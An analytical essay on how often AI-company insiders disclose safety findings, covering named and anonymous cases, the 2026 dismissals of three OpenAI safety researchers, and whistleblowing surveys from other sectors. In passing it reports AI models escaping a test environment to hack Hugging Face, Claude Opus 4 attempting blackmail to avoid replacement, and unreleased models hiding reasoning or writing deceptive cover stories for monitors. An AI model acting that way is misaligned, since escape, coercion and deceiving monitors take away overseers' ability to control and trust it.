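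Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was frightened by the pace of AI development. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter saying that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, wrote in The New York Times that she had left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT. None of the three disclosed a test result. Adler and Sharma had worked close to such results, but their statements are equally consistent with their having known more than they could say and with their having had nothing specific to reveal.

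In October 2025, OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam publicly objected to the company's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it, acknowledging that speaking out might put his career at risk. He stayed, and in February 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team he led and made him its chief futurist.

### The cases together

The table leaves out the departures and open letter of May to July 2024, which mostly concerned exit agreements.

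| Insider and date | What they disclosed, and to whom | Form | At the company then? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine, Google, 2022 | Chat transcripts, to the public | Leak | Yes | Fired |
| Unnamed researchers, OpenAI, 2023 | Reported warning about a discovery, to the board | Internal report | Yes | Not known |
| Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Images from his own tests, to both companies, officials and the press | Internal report, report to authorities, public warning | Yes | Kept his job; some prompts blocked |
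| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Security memo, to the board; planning document, to outside researchers | Internal report and alleged leak | Yes | Fired |
| Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Not public | Alleged leak | Yes | Fired |
| Unnamed sources, OpenAI, May 2024 | Broken promise of computing power, to Fortune | Leak | Not public | None known |
| Two unnamed people, OpenAI, July 2024 | Hacker's break-in, to The New York Times | Leak | Not public | None known |
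| Three unnamed people, OpenAI, July 2024 | Hurried tests, to The Washington Post | Leak | Not public | Company promised more time |
| Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security and rushed work, to the Senate | General warning | No | None known |
| Balaji, OpenAI, 2024 | Opinion on copyright, to The New York Times | General warning | No | Named in a lawsuit; died in November |
| Adler, OpenAI, 2025 | Fear about the pace of AI, to the public | General warning | No | Became a public commentator |
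| Eight unnamed people, OpenAI, 2025 | Shorter tests, to the Financial Times | Leak | Not public | Questions from Congress |
| Unnamed employee, Meta, 2025 | Rules allowing chatbots to flirt with children, to Reuters | Leak | Yes | Meta changed the rules |
| Unnamed staff, xAI, 2025–26 | What Grok produced, and internal documents, to the press | Leak | Some | Criminal investigations |
| Achiam, OpenAI, 2025 | Criticism of subpoenas, to the public | General warning | Yes | Kept his job |
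| Cunningham, OpenAI, 2025 | Pressure on economic research, to colleagues | Internal report | Leaving | Others told WIRED |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | General fears, to the public | General warning | Leaving | None known |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Objection to advertising, to The New York Times | General warning | No | None known |

Three of these 18 disclosures, by Lemoine, Jones and the xAI staff, included evidence of what a model did. Thirteen were opinions or accounts of how a company behaved. The contents of the other two, the board letter and whatever Izmailov allegedly passed on, aren't public.

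Of the eleven people named, five were still working at their companies and had not announced plans to leave. Three of the five lost their jobs after their employers accused them of mishandling confidential material. Jones and Achiam, who kept their jobs, criticised their employers openly without using confidential material. This is what one would expect from the law and the contracts, but five people are too few to establish a pattern.

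People who spoke up generally either gave their names or disclosed confidential material, but not both. Of the seven clear leaks, six came from unnamed people and one from Lemoine. Unnamed critics can reveal more, but they are harder to question.

Leaking anonymously may be getting harder. In February 2026 one unnamed source told The Information that OpenAI's security staff had been feeding news stories into a special version of ChatGPT. It had access to the company's internal messages, emails and documents, and could suggest who had seen the information in a story. The tool would work best for tracing leaks of a safety finding that only a few people had seen.

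Thirteen of the 18 cases came from OpenAI. Perhaps it treated safety worse than its competitors did, or perhaps its staff were quicker to complain and journalists had better contacts there. None came from Google DeepMind, which could mean that there was less to disclose or that insiders kept quiet.

### The selection problem

The leak rate is the share of AI companies' alarming safety findings that insiders disclosed to outsiders. For the period before July 2026, outsiders can roughly count the disclosed findings, but only the companies could count the total, and they may not keep a list. If insiders disclosed three findings, the table would look the same whether the companies made six, for a leak rate of 50%, or 300, for a rate of 1%.

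Even *L* is uncertain, because an insider may have given a test record to a regulator in confidence, or described one to a friend at a safety nonprofit, without any journalist finding out. Outsiders would probably never hear of an internal report that led a company to fix a problem.

Whether a case becomes public also depends on what happened to the person. Outsiders know Izmailov's name in this context because OpenAI fired him. A colleague who shared a similar document without being noticed wouldn't appear in the table, so the table probably overstates how often companies punish people for sharing information. Newspapers also choose which cases to report. Readers immediately understand why a chatbot shouldn't flirt with children, but an editor may reject a story about an ambiguous reading from a monitoring tool. The table may lack technical findings partly because they are harder for journalists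 to explain.

Campaigners narrow the set of cases further when they compile lists. AIWI started with more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, six of them with named people. It reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that attracted none would probably not be on the list. AIWI contacted the whistleblowers about their stories but did not contact the companies.

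AIWI found sixteen anonymous disclosures in a single year and argues from this that they now far outpace named ones. That may be true, but some of the sixteen only loosely involve AI insiders. One relies on federal employees describing how the government used Grok, and another on a former Pentagon official's account of a contract. Ten of the sixteen aren't in the table because they concern matters such as data-centre deals, military contracts or Sam Altman's dealings with his board.

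News of the hacker's break-in took about fifteen months to reach the press, but such delays can be measured only for secrets that eventually came out. Others that staff learned in the same month as they learned of the break-in may still be secret.

Companies' own publications reveal a small part of *N*. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic published test results in which its Claude Opus 4 model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Some staff must have known about the results before then, but no one seems to have leaked them. People have little reason to leak a finding they expect their employer to publish, though, so cases like this are weak evidence of what staff would have done if Anthropic had kept the results secret.

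## What insiders have disclosed since July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Over the next five months, far more AI staff spoke out than in the previous four years, many of them under their own names. Most warned outsiders but gave them no new information they could check.

### Signatures, resignations and interviews

After the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story on KJZZ. They wrote that governments and industry might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who coined the term "pacing", counted 1,386 signatories, including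 herself. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes her guess that this was 8–10% of everyone at the leading labs.

The open letter of June 2024 had thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 was much safer because some of the bosses signed too, so their employees weren't defying them. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The 2024 letter also asked companies to give up some of their power over staff, so executives had more reason to resist it. *Pacing the Frontier* was a general warning that showed how many insiders were worried but not what they had seen.

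Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026 and then at Anthropic, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

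Most of what Coxon wrote was opinion. The part closest to evidence was his account of what colleagues had told him. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, then admit their fears in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they expected nobody else to behave responsibly.

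Some of his colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's description. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on how people can supervise very capable models, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Neither company seems to have punished these men.

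Coxon trained models and didn't test them for danger, so he may never have been in the need-to-know group for an alarming finding. He resigned days after METR, an outside evaluator, published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and he told The Wall Street Journal that the report had been a turning point for him. The report was an authorised disclosure, since OpenAI had let METR investigate the attack with help from another nonprofit, Redwood Research.

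Employees then leaked the reaction inside Anthropic, though the leaked messages contained only opinions. The New York Times saw messages from a company chat in which one employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying" (*Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, republished by The Straits Times). A dozen employees across OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google described private dinners and encrypted chats about how to raise awareness of the risks. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development. Some staff formed groups, such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

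David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each major model, so he probably knew a good deal about both what the tests found and what the company published. He resigned in late September and explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company sprinted from one launch to the next without enough care and was too optimistic about solving problems as they came up. He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields. He doesn't seem to have said that OpenAI kept any result out of a system card. The company replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

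Palisade Research, a nonprofit, also published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on a website, frominside.ai. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

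Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. But the interviews do show what a current employee can say publicly and keep their job. Nanda had signed the 2024 letter under his own name, and two years later he was still at DeepMind, giving his odds of extinction on camera. His estimate shows how worried he is, but it isn't a safety finding, and viewers can't tell whether a particular test worried him.

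### The leaks in September

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Since late 2024, AI companies have built models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People and monitoring software can read this "chain of thought" and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. A model that writes out less of its reasoning is harder to check.

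OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused", but he also said he was worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. So the leak got a senior executive to discuss the problem publicly. It described a design, not a test result, but it bore more directly on safety than anything in Coxon's thread. Competitors would also want to know about the design, so a company could defend keeping it secret even though the design was the safety problem.

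The New York Times published the best-documented leak of the period on 29 September. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

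The reporters saw the messages, so the story relies on more than an anonymous complaint. The emails are good evidence that staff warned the company and that executives put the schedule first. They don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, and the story doesn't include the model's name or any test results. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

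People outside OpenAI described similar treatment. Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

But OpenAI does sometimes listen to its staff. The day before the New York Times story appeared, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised.

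The two employees had raised concerns inside the company for months, but the public didn't learn of their emails until more than two months after the attack. They may not have wanted to go outside the company before then, or they may have tried and found no interested journalist. Poor monitoring of a test isn't much of a news story until a model escapes. The attack showed the employees that they had been right and gave editors a reason to print what they knew. If most insiders wait for an event like this, leaks will more often help explain disasters than prevent them.

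### The October dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The events leading up to the dismissals go back to the argument about readable reasoning. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor chains of thought. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included Pachocki.

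In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a copy without the company's secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

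Within weeks of The Information's story about Astra, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information, and METR has since hired him.

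The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put nothing in writing.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with outsiders, including METR, in ways the company hadn't approved | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
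| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI gave a more general public account, telling CBS News that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" in how people with access to confidential data handled its research. On 9 October its research leaders posted a longer statement, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied ever having fired anyone for raising concerns and promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator.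 A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee the day before the company's long statement. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. They denied being The Information's source. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work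 with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI said it agreed with the three main recommendations. Both sides accept that the researchers had been in contact with outsiders and that Wang had opened an email meant for an executive. OpenAI hasn't publicly said that any of the three researchers was The Information's source or specified what information they mishandled.

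There are good arguments on OpenAI's side. Its designs are very valuable to competitors, and prosecutors had recently accused a man of bugging its meeting rooms, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss why they fired someone. The company had also tolerated public criticism from these people. Balesni had written on social media that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If the company had wanted to fire people for their opinions, it could have done so earlier. Disappearing messages are also a problem for an investigator, because neither the employee who uses them nor his employer can prove what he wrote.

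The researchers also have a strong case. OpenAI fired all three at the same hour but apparently gave them three different reasons. The reason it gave Korbak described work it had assigned to him. Wang's is odd if OpenAI had no objection to her access, unless the company thinks she misused what she read. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin judged that the reasons were probably pretexts, citing The Wall Street Journal's reporting that the dismissals grew out of a leak inquiry. The nearest precedent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him in 2024 for taking a security concern to the board. thezvi points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner explicitly which act got him fired.

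Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes his hope that it was a "badly executed investigation" by people who were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer. This explanation fits the public facts about as well as retaliation or a real breach, and outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the company's evidence.

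Colleagues deciding whether to talk to someone outside may not need to decide who is telling the truth. If OpenAI had published a clear account of a serious breach, they would know what to avoid. Without one, the safest course is to avoid outside researchers altogether. If the three are telling the truth, the real source of the Astra story went unpunished while people who had only campaigned on the same issue lost their jobs. A potential leaker would then have to consider the risk to her friends as well as to herself.

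### What Axios's sources told and what they kept back

The next big disclosure came on 24 November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that:

- both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to make them safe enough to release;
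- these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests;
- the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning completely, or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them;
- staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

Some of the sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

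The most important item is the cover stories, the false reasoning that a model wrote for its monitors. This is close to what the San Francisco researcher has in her test records, so Axios's readers did learn of a safety finding, though only from one sentence. Axios didn't name the model or the company that tested it, give a date, describe the test, quote a document or report how often the model did this. The frequency matters because a model that writes a cover story in one run out of 10,000 is a different problem from one that does it in half of them. The sources knew about "internal debates", but they may not all have seen the results.

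Without these details, outside experts couldn't check the finding. The companies didn't have to deny anything specific, and they didn't do so in their replies to Axios. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

The sources had good reasons to be vague. More than two dozen people described the same general problem, so an employer would struggle to trace any one of them. If a source had described a particular test, their employer could have looked up who had read the result.

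Some of this was already public. By early October OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased research model had written instructions in its own notes to ignore its guardrails. The new information was that the trouble affected the best models at both companies, and that many employees no longer believed they could release these models safely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), a summary of the Axios story, describes a split between researchers who think people will always find a way to control AI and those who want all new training to stop.

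### What had followed by December

After the dismissals, Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a "demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. After the Axios story, he called for the public to hear directly from the employees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Senator Brian Schatz said waiting until the new year to act was "absolutely indefensible".

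*Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credited Coxon's resignation with getting three senators who usually disagree about AI behind the same bill. Representative Ted Lieu cited the resignation as a reason to pass a "kill switch" bill, but one senator blocked a bill of that kind eight days after Coxon resigned.

News outlets do not seem to have reported any lawsuit or agency action over the dismissals by early December. Regulators who did act focused on the models. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

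The companies changed their policies on outside evaluators more than their policies on staff who speak out. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems in October, it told its own employees to share information with them, except for details such as model architectures that it said had a high risk of leaking. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If a company has told its employees to talk to METR, it matters less whether California law would protect an employee who did so without permission.

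But the exception for architectures would cover designs like the one The Information described in September. An employee worried that a new design made a model harder to monitor could tell METR that monitoring had got worse, but not why. Wang also worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If staff don't mention a test, evaluators may not know to ask for it.

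According to Wiblin, Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluations. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. The leaker may have been someone in Washington rather than an employee. The leak worked so fast partly because anyone could read the bill and judge it.

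### Whether later disclosure became more likely

General warnings became easier to give. An AI researcher who said in 2023 that her employer's technology might kill everyone could expect odd looks from colleagues. By late 2026 she could point to a letter that Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Coxon's posts also showed that an unknown 27-year-old could get the Senate's attention without revealing any secrets. That probably encourages others to resign publicly. It may also make some people less likely to leak, because a public warning carries much less legal risk and can reach more readers.

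Private contact with outsiders probably became riskier, at least at OpenAI. Staff there now know that investigators may ask for their personal phones and that the company may hold disappearing messages against them. Korbak's report that former colleagues are afraid has some independent support. Shortly after the dismissals, thezvi noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented on them, although its staff are usually talkative online. Those employees may have thought they didn't know enough to comment.

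Staff still talked to Axios for its November story, which suggests that the dismissals didn't silence everyone, but we don't know how many people decided to keep quiet. If Wang's guess about the share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* is right, the leading labs employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people, and Axios heard from fewer than one in 500 of them. Some of its sources worked at Anthropic, which had not dismissed any of these three people. Others may have talked to Axios before October.

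The kind of evidence insiders disclosed may be more informative than the number of sources. Before the dismissals, employees showed the New York Times emails and chat messages. Afterwards, Axios's sources gave descriptions. People would behave this way if they had learned that they could talk to reporters and keep their jobs, but would be fired for copying documents. But two stories by different reporters are weak evidence for this, and a reporter may see documents that she agrees not to mention.

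Leaks could also become more common while a smaller share of alarming findings gets out. According to Axios's sources, the models inside the companies are becoming more powerful and harder to control, so employees probably have more to be alarmed about. If findings tripled and leaks doubled, newspapers would have more to print, but outsiders would learn about a smaller share of the findings.

Insiders rarely admit in public that they are holding something back. Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, came close on 26 October in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026). He explained that he had favoured emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and he hoped that former colleagues would "fill in the rest of the picture". He wrote that a co-founder had boasted of his contacts in Washington,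 and that a recruiter had asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity.

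## Surveys and company data on whistleblowing in other sectors

Surveys of whole workforces include people who kept quiet, unlike the record of AI insiders' disclosures. In most of these surveys, about two-thirds of the people who saw wrongdoing say they told someone. Hardly any say they told a journalist.

### What American federal employees did

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals against dismissal, surveyed staff across the government in 2010. About 42,000 people answered, 58% of those asked (*Blowing the Whistle*, 2011). Of these, 11.1% had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year, or had direct evidence of it. Most of it was mundane. When asked about the most serious case, 39% chose waste from a badly managed programme, and only 4.6% chose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

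The board then asked these employees whom they had told. They could give more than one answer.

| Whom they told | Share of those who saw wrongdoing |
|---|---|
| A co-worker | 35.9% |
| Nobody (did not report it) | 35.0% |
| Their immediate supervisor | 33.4% |
| A family member or friend | 20.5% |
| A higher-level supervisor | 19.9% |
| The agency's inspector general | 5.1% |
| A member of Congress or their staff | 1.8% |
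| The news media | 0.6% |
| An advocacy group outside the government | 0.6% |

The share who told someone with the power to act about the wrongdoing is between 33.4% and 65%. The lower figure counts only those who told their supervisor, while the higher one includes people who told only a spouse or a colleague.

About 4,700 respondents had seen wrongdoing, so 0.6% is roughly 28 people. Such a small number makes the figure imprecise, and someone who had leaked documents might not admit it on a government questionnaire. But even if the board's survey missed two-thirds of the witnesses who went to the press, the true share would be under 2%. Federal law protects some of these employees' disclosures to the press, as the air marshal Robert MacLean's case established, so they might well go to the press more often than people without such protection.

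Of the employees who reported, 43% said others had identified them as the source. Among those identified, 44% said nothing happened to them, 7% said their managers gave them credit, 22% said they suffered a reprisal, and 13% said they were threatened. When the board asked identified employees a slightly different question about the past year, 36% said they had experienced a reprisal or a threat. If none of the unidentified employees were punished or threatened, about 15% of everyone who reported experienced one or the other.

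The most common form of reprisal was shunning by colleagues or managers, mentioned by 64% of those who suffered reprisals, followed by verbal harassment and poor performance appraisals. These are employees' own accounts, and some may have blamed a deserved appraisal on their whistleblowing. On the other hand, the board surveyed only current staff, so it missed anyone whom an agency had fired for good. The board's newsletter also warned about data from its 2021 survey on illegal personnel practices that "we cannot use it to state what actually happened", according to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023).

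What people believe still affects whether they report. In 2010 about 1% of all respondents said that managers had punished or threatened them for reporting in the past year. But 8.1% of federal staff perceived reprisals for whistleblowing that year, and 14.3% did in 2016, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing Number of Federal Employees Report an Increase in Discrimination*. The questions differed, but the gap suggests that several people witness each punishment. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, everyone who worked there heard about it.

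### What company employees did

Private-sector staff also report mostly to people they know. The Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit now called the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, has surveyed American employees since 1994. Its *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) analyses the 2011 survey, in which 45% of employees had seen misconduct in the past year and 65% of those had reported it. Direct supervisors received 56% of first reports, higher managers 26%, hotlines 5%, and people outside the company 3%.

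Eventually, 18% of those who reported misconduct told someone outside the company, or about 12% of everyone who had seen it. Of those who went outside, 84% had tried to report internally first, and only 2% of employees went outside without ever telling their employer. The outside recipient could be a regulator or the police as well as a journalist, so the share who leaked must be smaller than 12%. But half of the thirty famous whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied made their first report outside. Famous whistleblowers seem to be unusual in this respect, so people who picture them as typical may overestimate how quickly employees report outside.

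The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) describes a more recent online survey of 75,495 employees in 42 countries. Its *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives American figures from more than 2,800 people. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, asked similar questions in the survey covered by its *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024). IÉSEG's *IBE 2024 Ethics at Work survey* (2024) describes the sample as more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries.

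| Survey | Saw wrongdoing in the past year | Of those, reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, US federal staff, 2010 | 11% | 65%, including people who told only friends or co-workers |
| Ethics Resource Center, US companies, 2011 | 45% | 65% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US companies, 2023 | 46% | 64% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, median of 42 countries, 2022–23 | 65% | 72% |
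| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | 25% | About two-thirds |

The share who saw wrongdoing varies so much mainly because the questions differ between surveys. The federal survey asked for direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity, while the Ethics & Compliance Initiative now counts anyone who saw at least one of 26 types of misconduct. The share of witnesses who reported it varies much less, though other surveys found lower figures. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, an article by Wetherell and Pendell for the polling company Gallup, puts it at 40%, and Ethisphere (2024), a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, puts it at 50%.

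Changes over time are even less reliable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that a record 69% of Americans who witnessed misconduct had reported it, and that retaliation had doubled from 22% in 2013 to 44%. Seven years later, the organisation gave the 2017 reporting rate as 75%. It had changed its questions in the meantime, so a rise or fall of a few points between editions means little.

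The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's estimates of retaliation are consistently higher than the federal board's. In 2023, 49% of Americans who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation, and the median across the 42 countries was 46%. These figures cover everyone who reported misconduct, whereas the board's 36% covered only people who had been identified as the source of a report. According to the Initiative, the first retaliation usually comes within three weeks of the report.

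### What people say they would do

Surveys that ask AI staff whether they would speak up will probably overstate how many would. In a 2020 Gallup survey, nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it, more than twice the share who did. Ethisphere found a similar gap, as 93% said they would report and 50% of witnesses did.

The gap also affects what people say about their reasons. The Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its respondents, including those who had never seen wrongdoing, what would matter to them in deciding whether to report. Danger to people's lives came first, at 97%, and a cash reward came last, at 16%. Few people will tell a government survey that they would ignore a danger to people's lives or report only for money. The board's other list is probably more informative because the answers are less flattering. There, 74% said that having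 enough proof would affect their decision, 58% worried that the event might not be serious enough, and 54% worried that nobody would do anything about it. Only 37% mentioned possible suspension, demotion or dismissal.

In the Ethics Resource Center's 2005 survey, 59% of people who had kept quiet about misconduct believed that nobody would take corrective action, and 46% feared retaliation. Ethisphere found the two reasons equally common, at 48% each. A company could therefore keep staff from taking concerns outside by acting on what they report, even if it did nothing about their fear of retaliation. In Gallup's survey, the reporting rate was 24 percentage points higher among respondents who strongly agreed that their employer would do what is right.

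People with more power and security were more likely to report misconduct. In the 2011 survey, 80% of managers who saw misconduct reported it, against 54% of other staff. The rate was 78% among people whose finances had become more secure over the previous two years and 57% among those whose finances had become less secure. Of those who felt able to question managers without fear, 74% reported, compared with 51% of those who feared retaliation. This doesn't prove that security makes people report. A company that treats its staff well may make them both feel secure and be more willing to report, and people who reported a problem and came to no harm are likely to say afterwards that they aren't afraid.

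### What company records add

Company records let researchers study what happened without relying on self-reports. The best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), covers all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who exposed each one.

*Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (Business Ethics, 2010) summarises results for 216 cases, of which 64 came out through the company's own governance and 152 through other people. Employees were the largest of the outside groups, with 17%, followed by short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) with 15%, financial analysts with 14%, the media and industry regulators with 13% each, auditors with 11% and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 7%. These percentages add up to 90%, but outside groups revealed only 70% of all cases, so the percentages are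 almost certainly shares of the 152. Employees therefore revealed about 26 cases, or 12% of all 216.

Among employee whistleblowers whose names were known, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many told interviewers or reporters that they wouldn't do it again. The 82% figure is much higher than the retaliation rates in surveys, probably because exposing a fraud in public is a more hostile act than telling a supervisor about false expense claims.

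In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government, such as those under the False Claims Act, influenced who came forward and didn't produce more frivolous suits. Only 16% of federal employees said a cash award would matter to them, but exposing fraud can end a career, so a reward of several million dollars may tempt people whom a small bonus wouldn't.

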